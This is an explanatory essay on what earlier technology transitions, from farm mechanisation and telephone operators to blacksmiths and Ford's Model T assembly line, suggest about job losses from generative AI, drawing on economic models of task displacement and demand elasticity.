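# Farms, forges, Ford's factories and middle managers: what past technology transitions say about AI job loss

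## What it takes to compare AI with an earlier technology

Technological unemployment occurs when machines take over work faster than displaced workers find other jobs. The British economist John Maynard Keynes named it in 1930, but the worry is much older. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for the first automated knitting machine because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects. Today the worry is about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code, images or actions on request, which came into wide use in late 2022. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a November 2026 article in Chicago Booth Review, presents recent warnings alongside older ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that within five years half of entry-level office jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent. In 1965 the Nobel laureate Herbert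 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but he was wrong about the date.

People on both sides of this argument appeal to the past. Optimists point out that machines have been destroying jobs for two centuries while total employment kept growing. They often cite farming, which shrank to a small share of American employment without causing lasting mass unemployment. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that if automation caused permanent unemployment, the tractor should have "broken the labor market forever". Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, likewise calls history "a helpful guide". Quartz reviews farms, electrified factories and cash machines in *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, but doubts that the pattern will hold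 for AI.

The other side points to those who never recovered. Engines replaced working horses almost completely. Among people, the standard case is the British handloom weavers and frame knitters. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) recounts how factories wiped out their small workshops after 1815, but also concludes that predictions of mass technological unemployment were, by and large, wrong. By many estimates, wages in the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity, so a weaver in 1820 could be right to fear the power loom even if the weaver's grandchildren earned more because of it.

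### How an argument from analogy works

Anyone who reasons from tractors to AI is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) breaks such arguments into parts: a known case (the source), a new case (the target), the features they share, and a further feature of the source that the arguer infers the target also has. The hopeful argument about AI has the same form as one the philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785. He noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and inferred that they might also support life.

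| | Source: farm machinery | Target: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Machines did tasks that people used to do, at lower cost | AI does tasks that people used to do, at lower cost |
| Known difference | Machines replaced mainly strength and dexterity | AI also reads, writes, compares and reasons |
| Further feature | Employment in the whole economy kept growing | Employment in the whole economy will keep growing (inferred) |

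The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two tests of an analogy that are better than counting similarities, since some similarities are irrelevant. Her causal condition requires that, in the earlier case, the shared features be causally connected to the feature being inferred in the new case. Her second condition rules out the analogy if the new case is known to lack something essential to that causal connection.

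Both tests apply here. As farming became cheaper, Americans stayed employed because factories, shops and offices wanted people for work that machines could not yet do. Cheaper farming was not enough by itself. If AI can do the new work as well as the old, the difference in the table's middle row breaks the causal chain and the analogy fails. The difference matters much less if plenty of work remains that only people can do, or that they do at lower cost. A panel of economists covered in Weldon's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* left open whether this time is different.

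### Four questions for any earlier case

The causal story differs from one technology to the next, and four questions help to bring it out.

1. What did the machine replace: a task, an occupation or a whole kind of labour? A task is a single piece of work within a job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. AI is now entrenched in medical imaging, but radiologists also check findings against patient histories, judge urgency and sign reports, and the United States is short of them.

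2. What happened to demand for the product? If a machine makes something cheaper, people may buy a great deal more of it or hardly any more.

3. How long did the change take, compared with a working life? The telephone company AT&T needed nearly a century to automate the connecting of calls, because operators' work touched almost everything else the company did, as Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found. A slow change lets an occupation shrink through retirement. A fast one catches people in mid-career.

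4. Where did the displaced people go, and on what pay? It matters whether the weavers themselves found better work or only their children did.

The current dispute about AI is largely about the last two. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* traces the disagreement between the rival camps to different views on how fast AI will advance and spread through firms, and how strongly and quickly it will create new jobs.

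### Tasks, displacement and reinstatement

The usual framework for the first and last questions comes from *Automation and New Tasks*, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019). They treat production as a range of tasks. Producing a shirt, for example, involves designing it, making the fibre and yarn, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing, transport and sales. People or capital (machines and software) can do each task.

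When a machine takes over tasks that people used to do, demand for labour falls, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and so increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear in which people have a comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing it than others would, even if another producer is better at every task.

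In the simplest version of their model, tasks lie along a line of length one that ends at a point N. Machines do everything up to a point I and people do the rest, so labour's share of income is N − I. Automation pushes I up and new tasks push N up. Total pay equals output (strictly, value added) multiplied by labour's share. If a new machine cuts the share of tasks people do from 60 per cent to 50 per cent, output has to grow by 20 per cent to keep total pay the same.

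Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are good enough to replace people but not good enough to make the product much cheaper, such as automated customer service. On this account, a so-so machine can harm workers more than a highly productive one, provided that the productive one leaves people some tasks. If it left none, labour's share of income would be zero however much output grew.

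The early mechanisation of American farming shows the forces working together. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent, a clear sign of displacement. But demand for labour rose across the whole economy because production was shifting towards industry, which used more labour for each dollar of output, and because new factory and clerical jobs raised labour's share within industry from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890.

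Reinstatement has not always kept pace with displacement, though. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered American labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent. For 1987 to 2017, the figures are 0.70 and 0.35 per cent. They measured both effects indirectly, using changes in each industry's labour share that wages and the cost of capital could not explain, and counted falls as displacement and rises as reinstatement. A fall caused by weaker competition between firms would therefore look like automation. Still, the estimated slowdown in reinstatement is a reason not to assume that new work will always arrive as fast as it once did.

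### When cheaper output means more jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, answers the second question for a single industry with one line of algebra. If each worker produces A units, L workers produce A × L. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, the price is the wage divided by A, so doubling A halves the price. Employment is then the number of units buyers want at that price, divided by A.

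How much customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e stays constant, sales grow by a factor of A^e. Each worker makes A times as much, so employment changes by a factor of A^e / A, or A^(e−1). Employment therefore grows if e is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

If output per worker doubles and e = 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level. Since each worker makes twice as much, the industry needs about 41 per cent more workers. With e = 0.3, sales rise only to 1.23 times their old level and employment falls by about 38 per cent. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the limiting case, in which buyers want no more calculators than before. Ten workers make one calculator a day each, a new method lets each make ten, and the firm dismisses nine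 of them.

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen's estimates for three American industries, which he calls very rough, all drop from well above 1 to nearly zero.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will hang cloth draperies only if cloth is cheap. While a product is expensive, each price cut leads to new uses and new buyers. Once most people have what they want, further cuts increase demand very little. Employment in all three industries therefore grew for decades as machines improved, including during the years of Ford's assembly line, and later shrank as machines kept improving.

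The rule assumes that wages and incomes stay constant, but both rose in the nineteenth century, and richer customers would have bought more cloth at any given price. It also assumes that labour is the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of a product and the other half doesn't change, doubling A cuts the price by a quarter instead of a half, and with e = 1.5 employment falls by about 23 per cent instead of rising by 41 per cent.

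The assumption that matters most for AI is that extra output needs extra people. Bessen notes that higher demand doesn't help workers once machines have replaced them completely, but considers such replacement historically rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operators had disappeared mainly through automation by 2010. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can hire AI workers as well as human ones, so extra output need not mean extra people. With an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple rule predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. Reduced hiring accounted for more of the loss than dismissals did. The loss nearly disappeared only at elasticities of 4 and above. These results come from a model, not measurements, but they suggest that the threshold of 1 is too low wherever AI can also fill the new posts.

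### An occupation, a person and an economy

"AI will destroy jobs" can mean that an occupation will shrink, that its current workers will be worse off, or that unemployment will rise across the economy. None of these implies the others. An occupation can shrink without harming its workers if they retire and young people choose other work, and one industry can lose jobs while the rest grow.

The clearest evidence of how far they can diverge comes from telephone operators, who connected calls by hand and held one of the most common jobs for American women in 1920. Over the next two decades, AT&T mechanised more than half the national network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used the differences in timing to compare cities that had switched to dial telephones with cities that had not.

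The occupation collapsed. After a city's switch, the number of young women working as operators fell at once by 50 to 80 per cent.

The women already working as telephone operators fared badly when their cities switched to dial. Feigenbaum and Gross traced operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. The switch reduced an operator's chance of still having that job ten years later by 8 to 9 percentage points, and by 12 to 14 points if she was 26 or older at the start. Operators in these cities were also less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. A 1933 government report on 78 displaced operators found that after a year, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, many after a period of unemployment and at lower wages.

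Young women who came of working age after the switch were no less likely to have a job than those before them. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which looks like reinstatement. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had cut spending.

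This is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of a large occupation, but weaker evidence about a technology that reaches many occupations at once. Operators made up only about 2 per cent of young women's employment. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that AI could affect a far larger share of workers, though they expect few occupations to disappear as abruptly. Young women who would once have become operators could also take office jobs instead, but AI can now do clerical work too.

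## Blacksmiths and factory-made horseshoes, 1830s to 1950s

Writers on AI usually mention blacksmiths in a single sentence, saying that the car put them out of work. De La Torre (2025) names them among the trades that disappeared when cars replaced the horse and buggy, then argues that AI is worse because the car industry at least created new jobs. Seth's Blog's *Job churn* (2025) includes a passage, credited to the AI model Claude, which says the car industry "wiped out" blacksmiths, stable hands and carriage makers. Journalists told much the same story at the time. Old Magazine Articles' *Invention of the Car Brought on Many Changes* reproduces a column from the early car age whose writer declared that "the village smithy is no more" and that a concrete garage stood in its place.

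Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) attributes the decline of blacksmithing to industrial production rather than the car. That explanation fits the nineteenth century better, but the post wrongly adds that by 1900 too few smiths remained for the census to count them separately. The U.S. Census Bureau's occupation series lists about 220,000 blacksmiths, forgemen and hammermen in 1900, and more in 1910. The census of manufactures, a separate survey of workshops and factories, had stopped listing blacksmithing as an industry by the early 1900s.

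From the 1830s, factories took over making most of the goods that blacksmiths used to make. This changed smiths' daily work, but their number kept growing. It fell only after about 1910, when cars, trucks and tractors began to replace the horses and wagons that smiths looked after.

### Burden's horseshoe machines

A smith heated wrought iron or steel in a forge and shaped it with a hammer, chisel and anvil. The same shop might make ploughs, hoes, pots, axes and carriage wheels, do repairs, and shoe horses (Atack and Margo 2017, *Gallman Revisited*). Shoeing involved two separate jobs, making the shoe and fitting it to the horse.

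Henry Burden, a Scottish-born engineer who ran an ironworks at Troy, New York, mechanised horseshoe making. He patented a horseshoe machine in 1835 and spent the next few decades improving it. His 1857 version cut a length from a heated iron bar, bent it and pressed it into shape, making about 60 shoes a minute. A smith did each of those steps by hand, one shoe at a time. The machine's speed somewhat overstates the labour saved, because people still had to make the bar, tend the furnace and pack the shoes. Even so, a smith probably could not have matched the factory's price for an ordinary shoe.

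But factory shoes came in standard sizes, and hooves vary. The smith still had to pull off the old shoe, trim and level the hoof, pick the nearest size, hammer it to fit the hoof, and drive nails through the outer wall without hitting the living tissue behind it, all while the horse might resist. Horses also needed shoeing repeatedly, because hooves grow and shoes wear out. On city cobblestones, a horse might need new shoes about every ten days, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *When Horseshoers Convened In Cincinnati, Few Foresaw Their Looming Doom*.

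Burden's machine therefore replaced smiths in making horseshoes but not in fitting them. It may have helped smiths, since those who bought ready-made shoes could spend more of the day fitting them. Cheaper shoes may also have led owners to replace them more often, though the growing number of horses probably increased demand more.

### What factories took over between 1850 and 1870

Horseshoes were only one of the smith's products. To find out what happened to the others, Atack and Margo used the manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860 and 1870. Census takers asked each workshop with at least $500 of annual output what it made and what the products were worth. The published volumes left out the product lists, so Robert Gallman, an earlier historian of American output, gave up on separating smiths' goods from their services and counted none of their work as manufacturing. But many of the handwritten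 forms survive, and Atack and Margo used a national sample of them covering about 340 to 430 blacksmith shops per census.

The 1860 census listed 7,504 blacksmith shops with 15,720 workers, about two per shop. Only lumber mills, flour mills and shoemakers had more establishments. The published totals are a poor measure of growth. They fall from 10,373 shops in 1850 to 7,504 in 1860, then rise to 26,364 in 1870. The census office claimed to have looked harder for small workshops in 1870, and Civil War inflation had lifted many of them over the $500 minimum for being counted without any increase in what they produced.

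The product lists are more informative, but many smiths described their output only as "blacksmithing" or "jobbing", which could mean making a plough or mending one. Atack and Margo therefore calculated a lower figure by assuming that all these vague entries were services, and an upper figure by assuming that they contained the same mix of goods and services as the specific entries.

| Goods as a share of blacksmith shops' output | 1850 | 1860 | 1870 |
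|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | 28.9% | 24.1% | 15.4% |
| Upper estimate | 65.4% | 53.9% | 30.1% |

The two estimates for any one year are far apart, so we can't say with confidence whether the typical smith of 1850 mainly made goods or mainly repaired them. But both estimates fall by about half in twenty years. Both count horseshoeing as a service, so the decline is in other goods, such as tools and hardware.

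If we count only each shop's main product, farm implements and other tools fell from 11.5 per cent of the value in 1850 to 3.6 per cent in 1870, while repairs rose from 2.9 to 21.4 per cent. Hardware such as nails and hinges fell from 11.9 per cent to zero, but that drop deserves less weight because only about 2 per cent of the shops had made all of it. Work on carriages, wagons and wheels rose from 9 to nearly 12 per cent. So smiths were moving away from goods that factories made well and relying more on repairs and horse-drawn transport.

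Factories may have won because they were more productive than blacksmiths. Atack and Margo compared blacksmith shops whose main product was a farm implement with specialist firms making the same implement. With the same number of workers and the same capital and raw materials, the smiths produced about 45 per cent less of it by value. That figure overstates the gap in productivity, because the smiths' workers and materials also went into other jobs. When Atack and Margo compared total output instead, the gap shrank to between 11 and 14 per cent. They call the 14 per cent gap statistically significant, but it passes the usual 5 per cent test only if one rules out in advance that smiths could have been more productive. With just 225 establishments, the comparison suggests that specialists were probably more productive, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

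Moving into services may not have been bad for the smiths who managed it. Blacksmith shops that made fewer goods and did more repairs and shoeing had higher value added (the value of output minus the cost of materials) per worker, and they tended to be smaller. The share of smithies with one or two workers rose from 68 to 77 per cent between 1850 and 1870, while workshops of that size became less common in manufacturing as a whole.

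Some blacksmiths became manufacturers. John Deere was a blacksmith who devised a successful plough in the late 1830s, took a partner in 1843 to make more of them, and moved to Moline, Illinois, in 1848, where his company grew into a large manufacturer. The Studebaker brothers, who ran a blacksmith shop in the early 1850s, turned to making wagons and expanded on army contracts during the Civil War. Many more people with a talent for metalwork presumably took jobs in factories like these. Atack and Margo think so, but they have data on shops and cannot trace individual smiths into factory jobs.

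### A plough in 97 operations

The clearest evidence of how work changed inside those factories is in *Hand and Machine Labor*, a study that the US Commissioner of Labor published in 1899. Investigators compared an older hand method with a modern machine method for each of several hundred products. They broke both methods into operations and recorded the workers, the tools or machines, and the time that each operation took.

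Ploughs are a good example, because they were once a staple of the smithy.

| Making ten ploughs | Hand method | Machine method |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2 | 52 |
| Separate operations | 11 | 97 |
| Total working time | 1,180 hours | 37.5 hours |
| Labour cost | $54.46 | $7.90 |

Working time fell by about 97 per cent and labour cost by about 85 per cent. Cost fell less because factory workers earned about 21 cents an hour, while hand workers earned less than 5. The hand figures come from a much earlier period, so the pay gap reflects decades of rising wages as well as any difference in the work.

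The rise from 11 operations to 97 matters as much as the time saved. Two people who make a plough in 11 steps must each be good at several of them. When 52 workers share 97 steps, most do only one or two all day, and it is much easier to design a machine for one narrow step than for a whole craft. Some of the 97 steps were parts of what smiths had always done, while others were new work that existed only because of the machines. Atack and Margo describe the same mix of old and new tasks in the farm implement industry. The new tasks are an example of the reinstatement effect, but they went to whoever the factory hired, and the village smith might live a long way from it.

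### Counting smiths before and after the car

By 1900 smiths had faced factory competition for more than sixty years, yet there were more of them than ever. JF Ptak Science Books (2012), a bookseller's blog, lists 172,000 blacksmiths in 1880, about 1 per cent of all American workers. By 1910 the figure was 238,000, but the workforce had grown faster, so the smiths' share had dropped to about 0.6 per cent.

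The census series then declines. Census tables list car mechanics separately only from 1940. Earlier tables group them with machinists, toolmakers and other mechanics.

| Year | Blacksmiths, forgemen and hammermen | Machinists, mechanics and toolmakers combined | Car mechanics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 220,000 | 304,000 | – |
| 1910 | 238,000 | 520,000 | – |
| 1920 | 209,000 | 1,168,000 | – |
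| 1930 | 136,000 | 1,387,000 | – |
| 1940 | 99,000 | – | 448,000 |
| 1950 | 60,000 | – | 693,000 |

These counts include smiths in railway shops and factories, and forgemen and hammermen were mostly factory workers, so the left-hand column is not a count of village blacksmiths. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930* warns that many figures from before 1910 are only roughly comparable with later ones, and that a small change may come from a change in classification. That could explain the small rise between 1900 and 1910, but the fall of three quarters between 1910 and 1950 is too large to explain this way. By 1970 the census counted only about 10,000 blacksmiths, plus 16,000 forgemen and hammermen.

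The timing fits the spread of cars and, a little later, tractors. By 1910 repairs and shoeing had protected smiths from factory competition for decades, but specialising in this work had also left them dependent on the horse. When customers stopped keeping horses and wagons, demand for these tasks collapsed. In the terms of the task framework, this was different from the displacement caused by Burden's machine, because cars didn't take over the tasks smiths had been doing.

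People in the trade found its decline hard to foresee. When the Master Horseshoers' Protective Association met in Cincinnati in 1898, its members were worried about the bicycle. Cincinnati Magazine recounts that in April 1920 a local newspaper saw hope for the horse in official estimates that the number on American farms had risen over the previous decade, but Farm Collector puts the peak of the country's horse and mule population in that same year. In 1929 Charles Selzer, the chief horseshoer at a Cincinnati dairy, still expected businesses to give up trucks because they cost too much. He had some reason to, since all of the dairy's milkmen drove horse-drawn carts, which the firm kept until 1946. Motor vehicles spread unevenly, and a smith with a loyal customer could go on working for decades after the trade as a whole had begun to shrink.

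Retirement, death and a shortage of apprentices could explain most of the fall in the number of blacksmiths. As a rough estimate, if a career lasts forty years, ages are evenly spread and nobody new joins, retirement alone removes a quarter of the trade every ten years, and deaths remove some more. The number of smiths fell by 12 per cent in the 1910s, 35 per cent in the 1920s and 27 per cent in the 1930s, so some smiths probably had to leave in mid-career during the 1920s. Retirement could not absorb the loss of telephone operators' jobs in the same way, because most of those jobs in a city vanished at once when it switched to dial. The counts cannot confirm that smiths left mainly by retiring, however, since the totals could look the same if young smiths left for garages while old ones stayed at the forge.

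### Did smiths become mechanics?

Car repair had enough jobs for the blacksmiths who left their trade. The census counted about 139,000 fewer smiths in 1940 than in 1910, and it counted 448,000 car mechanics in 1940. If all the missing smiths had gone into car repair, they would have filled less than a third of those jobs. The skills also overlapped. Early cars broke often and spare parts could be hard to get, so someone who could forge or weld a replacement was useful. A well-equipped early garage might have its own blacksmith shop, according to FenderBender's *YesterWreck*.

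But the existence of jobs that smiths could have taken doesn't show that they took them. Census tables show how many people worked in each occupation, but not what those people did ten years earlier. Finding out would require tracing individual smiths from one census to the next, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone operators. Without that, the evidence is plentiful but anecdotal.

Farm Collector's *Change Comes to the Blacksmith Shop* reprints a sketch from the August 1918 issue of *Auto and Tractor Shop Magazine* about a smith who has repainted his "Horseshoeing" sign to read "Auto and Tractor Repairs". He has put a petrol pump where the oak tree used to stand and has not shod a horse in weeks. The writer presents him as one of thousands, but that number is rhetorical, and a magazine for car and tractor repair shops had an interest in promoting that story. The smith still gives his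 occupation as "Blacksmith" in the census. If many others did the same, the 1920 figure of 209,000 includes people who had already changed trades, and the decline in smithing began earlier than the table suggests.

In the same month the trade magazine *American Blacksmith* printed a comic poem with a different outcome. Timon T. Tinker, a smith for thirty-eight years, curses anyone who brings him a car and loses his customers. A young man whose only experience is tinkering with his own motorbike rents the old livery stable, opens the first garage in town and gets rich. The magazine was urging its readers to adapt, which suggests that quite a few of them had not. Newcomers could also enter car repair without forge experience, as the young man in the poem does, though stories of smiths turned mechanics tend to leave this out. A smith's experience gave him an advantage but did not keep others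 out of the trade.

Darcemont (2026), in *The last time my family was replaced by technology*, tells of a great-great-grandfather in a French village who shod horses, became a mechanic after the car arrived, and started a line of mechanics that lasted for generations. Darcemont, writing for software developers worried about AI, draws comfort from this but admits that it proves nothing, because the farriers who never made the switch left no such story. Nearly all evidence from family memory has this bias, since a smithy that closed in 1925 may have left no photographs or descendants to tell its story.

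The record of Cincinnati's horseshoers is useful because it begins with the whole group, not just the survivors. The journeymen's union once had more than 160 members, but it had fewer than two dozen by 1932 and ten when it disbanded in 1946. It is unclear where most of them went, but the few whose stories survive did not all go into garages. Henry Imholt, still shoeing horses in 1932, forged ice tongs when business was slow, though electric refrigerators were starting to replace ice delivery. Henry Luehrmann shod horses for a dairy until it gave up its carts in 1946, when he was in his fifties. The dairy moved him to its refrigeration department, and the dairy workers' union let him keep his seniority. Ten years later he told a reporter that refrigerator cabinets were easier than horses because they didn't kick, but that horses were more interesting. He came through the change well, in large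 part because he had an employer with other work to give him and a union that recognised his years of service, which a smith who owned a village shop did not have.

Some country smiths kept doing much of their old work without a particular job title. The writer who introduces the 1918 sketch for Farm Collector grew up in the 1940s and remembers a neighbour who welded new points on ploughshares, repaired the local cars and tractors, and built a farm wagon from an old truck chassis. Everyone knew him as the fix-it man, and a census taker might have recorded almost any occupation for him.

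### Why farriers are still here

A farrier trims and shoes horses' hooves, the part of the blacksmith's trade that has outlasted the rest. Nobody knows exactly how many farriers there are. In 1999 the Census Bureau telephoned the American Farriers Journal for a figure and published the magazine's best guess, crediting the magazine, of 27,500 full-time and part-time farriers in the United States. The magazine still gives the same estimate in 2026. It is at least plausible, because the country has about 7 million horses and a full-time farrier looks after about 300, which would mean about 23,000 full-time farriers if they did all the work. In practice, part-timers, vets and owners do some of it, and many horses go without shoes.

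Farriers still do much the same job that Burden's machines left to smiths in the 1850s. Factories supply shoes in standard sizes, but farriers have to trim the hoof, judge how the animal stands and fit the shoe, and they repeat this every few weeks. No machine has taken over that work, so the number of farriers depends mainly on the number of horses, which Americans now keep largely for riding and sport.

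## Ford's assembly line and the jobs around the car, 1908 to 1929

Blacksmiths kept their customers while most people could not afford a car. In 1908 more than half of the cars sold in the United States cost over $1,375, while a factory worker earned about $518 a year. In *The Model T*, Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025) compare cars at that time to yachts today. By 1919 many middle-class families owned a car, especially in the richer farming states. Eli and colleagues credit part of that change to the Ford Model T, which went on sale in late 1908.

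People often cite the Model T as an example of labour-saving methods creating jobs, because production, pay and employment at Ford all rose together. Henry Ford made the same argument in 1929.

### How Ford took the craft out of assembly

In 1908 the Ford Motor Company had about 450 employees, who mostly assembled parts bought from outside machine shops. The parts varied in size, so workers had to shape them to fit. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, report that in 1910 about two thirds of the workforce were foremen or mechanics whom the company rated skilled or highly skilled. Men like these had a lot of control over how they worked, and often hired and paid their own helpers.

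The company changed this in stages, starting in 1908, when Henry Ford decided to make only one model. That made it worth buying machines that could do just one job. One drilled 45 holes in an engine block and another dipped wooden wheels in varnish, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *From Henry Ford to Artificial Intelligence*. Machines also cut parts so precisely that they fit any car without filing. Engineers then rearranged the machines at the Highland Park factory, near Detroit, in the order each part needed them, so that people and parts travelled as little as possible.

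The moving line came last, and the company first tried it in April 1913 on the magneto, the device that makes the spark for the engine. Until then, one worker had assembled each magneto at a bench. On the line, each worker added a part or tightened a few nuts and passed the magneto on. In October the company extended the method to the chassis, the frame that carries the engine and wheels. Assembling a chassis took 12.5 hours of labour in the summer of 1913 and 2 hours 38 minutes that December.

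In 1914, Ford cut the time for final assembly of a chassis to about an hour and a half. Popular accounts, including the Post's, often describe this as a fall from 12 hours to 90 minutes for a whole car, but the 90 minutes leaves out the work of making the parts.

The moving line also explains only part of Ford's growth. When the chassis line started, the company had already raised annual output sixteenfold from the Model T's first year. Even in late 1913, most of its production workers were not on a moving line. Raff and Summers attribute the scale of production mainly to interchangeable parts and single-purpose machines. These removed the need to fit parts by hand, while the line removed much of the walking, fetching and waiting between tasks. But each car still took many people to build, so Ford hired more workers as it sold more cars.

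### Prices, output and a rough elasticity

| Year | Model T price | Price in 1910 dollars | Cars made | Ford employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908–09 | – | – | 10,660 | 450 |
| 1910 | $950 | $950 | – | – |
| 1913 | $600 | $586 | 170,211 | 13,623 |
| 1914 | $550 | $527 | 260,722 | 12,115 |
| 1915 | $490 | $449 | – | 18,028 |
| 1920 | $507 | $228 | over 900,000 | – |
| 1923 | – | – | over 2 million | – |
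| 1929 | – | – | – | over 100,000 |

Sources disagree about some of these figures. For 1913 Raff and Summers give 248,307 cars, probably because they use a different twelve-month period.

Under the demand rule, employment grows when the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Between the Model T's first year and 1913, output rose by a factor of 16. From 1910 to 1913, the price, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of 1.62. Since 1.62 raised to the power 5.7 is about 16, the implied elasticity is 5.7. Using the Post's early price of $825 as the starting point gives an elasticity of nearly 9. From 1913 to 1920, output rose at least 5.3 times and the real price fell by a factor of 2.57, which implies an elasticity of about 1.8. The drop between the two periods fits the pattern Bessen found, and the early figure of 5.7 is close to his 6.77 for cars in 1910.

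All of these figures probably overstate the effect of price, because they attribute every extra sale to cheaper cars. Incomes also rose, roads improved, lenders began to offer car loans, and the number of Ford dealers grew from about 1,500 in early 1909 to about 9,400 in 1923. Eli and colleagues point out that these changes were also partly results of car ownership. Drivers voted for roads, and large sales made it worthwhile for manufacturers to set up loan companies. So we can't isolate the effect of price by subtracting the effect of roads and credit.

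Comparing Canada with the United States gives a rough check on the price elasticity of demand for cars. A Model T cost about 20 to 50 per cent more in Canada, partly because of a tariff, and Canadians owned about half as many cars per person. If price alone explained the gap in ownership, the elasticity would be between 1.7 and 3.8. Americans were also about 50 per cent richer on average, so the true figure is presumably lower. But income can't explain the whole gap, because in 1929 Canada was richer than ten American states yet had fewer cars per person than every state except Alabama. An elasticity above 1 looks likely for the 1910s, though this evidence can't prove it.

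The evidence suggests that Ford found new car buyers as well as taking customers from its rivals. If it had only taken customers from rivals, a high elasticity for its cars would not have meant more jobs in the industry. Between 1908 and 1915, cars per person grew by 840 per cent in the least rural quarter of states and by 2,050 per cent in the most rural quarter. County records from the start of 1923 show more Model Ts per person in rural counties but no such pattern for other makes. Eli and colleagues acknowledge that farmers might have taken to cars in the 1910s anyway, but the Model T suited them unusually well because it was light, cheap to repair and high enough off the ground for bad roads.

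Ford's own workforce growth overstates the number of new jobs, because some of the 13,000 jobs at Highland Park had moved there from suppliers. Ford made about 24 cars per employee in 1908, before any of the new methods, and about 20 in 1914, when all other American car companies together made about 4. Ford's figure fell because it was making many more of its own parts by 1914, rather than because workers produced less. In 1908, people in other companies' machine shops had made most of those parts.

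### What the new methods did to the workers

Most of the new jobs required almost no training. A Yale engineering student who spent a summer at Ford reported that workers could master the movements in five to ten minutes. By 1914 three quarters of the workforce was foreign-born, and more than half had recently arrived from unindustrialised parts of southern and eastern Europe. Two journalists who studied the factory at the time wrote that the company preferred machine operators with "nothing to unlearn". The new methods opened factory work to people a craft shop would have hired only as helpers, but made craftsmen's skills much less valuable to Ford.

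Workers also lost control of their pace. "We regulated the speed of the men by the speed of the conveyor," Henry Ford recalled in *Moving Forward* (Ford and Crowther, 1931). He described the pace as moderate, but one labourer predicted that after another 86 days of putting on nut number 86, he would be "Nut No. 86 in the Pontiac bughouse", the local asylum.

Many workers left Ford. In 1913 the company needed an average of 13,623 workers, and 50,448 left during the year, a turnover rate of 370 per cent. This was high even for Detroit, where rates of 200 per cent were common. About 7,300 workers left in March alone, and 71 per cent of them stopped coming to work without giving notice. On an average day a tenth of the workforce was absent, and 1,300 or 1,400 people had to fill in at tasks they did not know.

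Monotony was only one possible cause of the turnover. John Lee, the company's first personnel manager, investigated in the summer of 1913 and blamed long hours, low pay, bad housing, poor shop conditions and, perhaps most of all, the way foremen treated their men. In October the company raised pay by 15 per cent, simplified its pay scales and stopped foremen from firing people at will. Turnover fell that month but seems to have risen sharply again in November and December.

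On 5 January 1914 the company announced the five-dollar day, which raised qualifying workers' minimum pay from about $2.34 to $5 a day and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. The company called about half of the $5 "profits". SUNY Press' *The Five Dollar Day* explains that workers received that half only if they met the company's standards of efficiency and home life. About 150 inspectors visited workers' homes, checking for dirt, drink, gambling and a lack of savings. Women did not qualify, and nor did most men under 22. Lee reported that 69 per cent of the workforce qualified within six months and 87 per cent within a year, while Henry Ford claimed 99 per cent.

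### Did Ford pay more than it had to?

The company expected the five-dollar day to cost $10 million in 1914, about half of its projected profits for the year. Henry Ford later called it one of the best cost-cutting moves the company ever made. Raff and Summers examined whether he could be right, as a test of efficiency wage theory. The theory holds that a company can sometimes increase its profits by paying above the market rate, because better-paid people work harder, stay longer or have higher morale.

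They first established that the pay was above the market rate. Ford didn't need to raise wages to find workers, because men were queuing at its gates even before the announcement. A week after it, about 12,000 men gathered outside the factory in near-zero weather, and the police drove them back with a fire hose. So many people moved to Detroit that the company eventually refused to hire anyone who had lived there for less than six months. Ford wasn't paying for better workers either, since its engineers were removing the need for skill. The turnover rate also fell to 54 per cent in 1914 and 16 per cent in 1915. If the $5 had only been fair compensation for unpleasant work, the workers who most disliked the bargain should have kept leaving.

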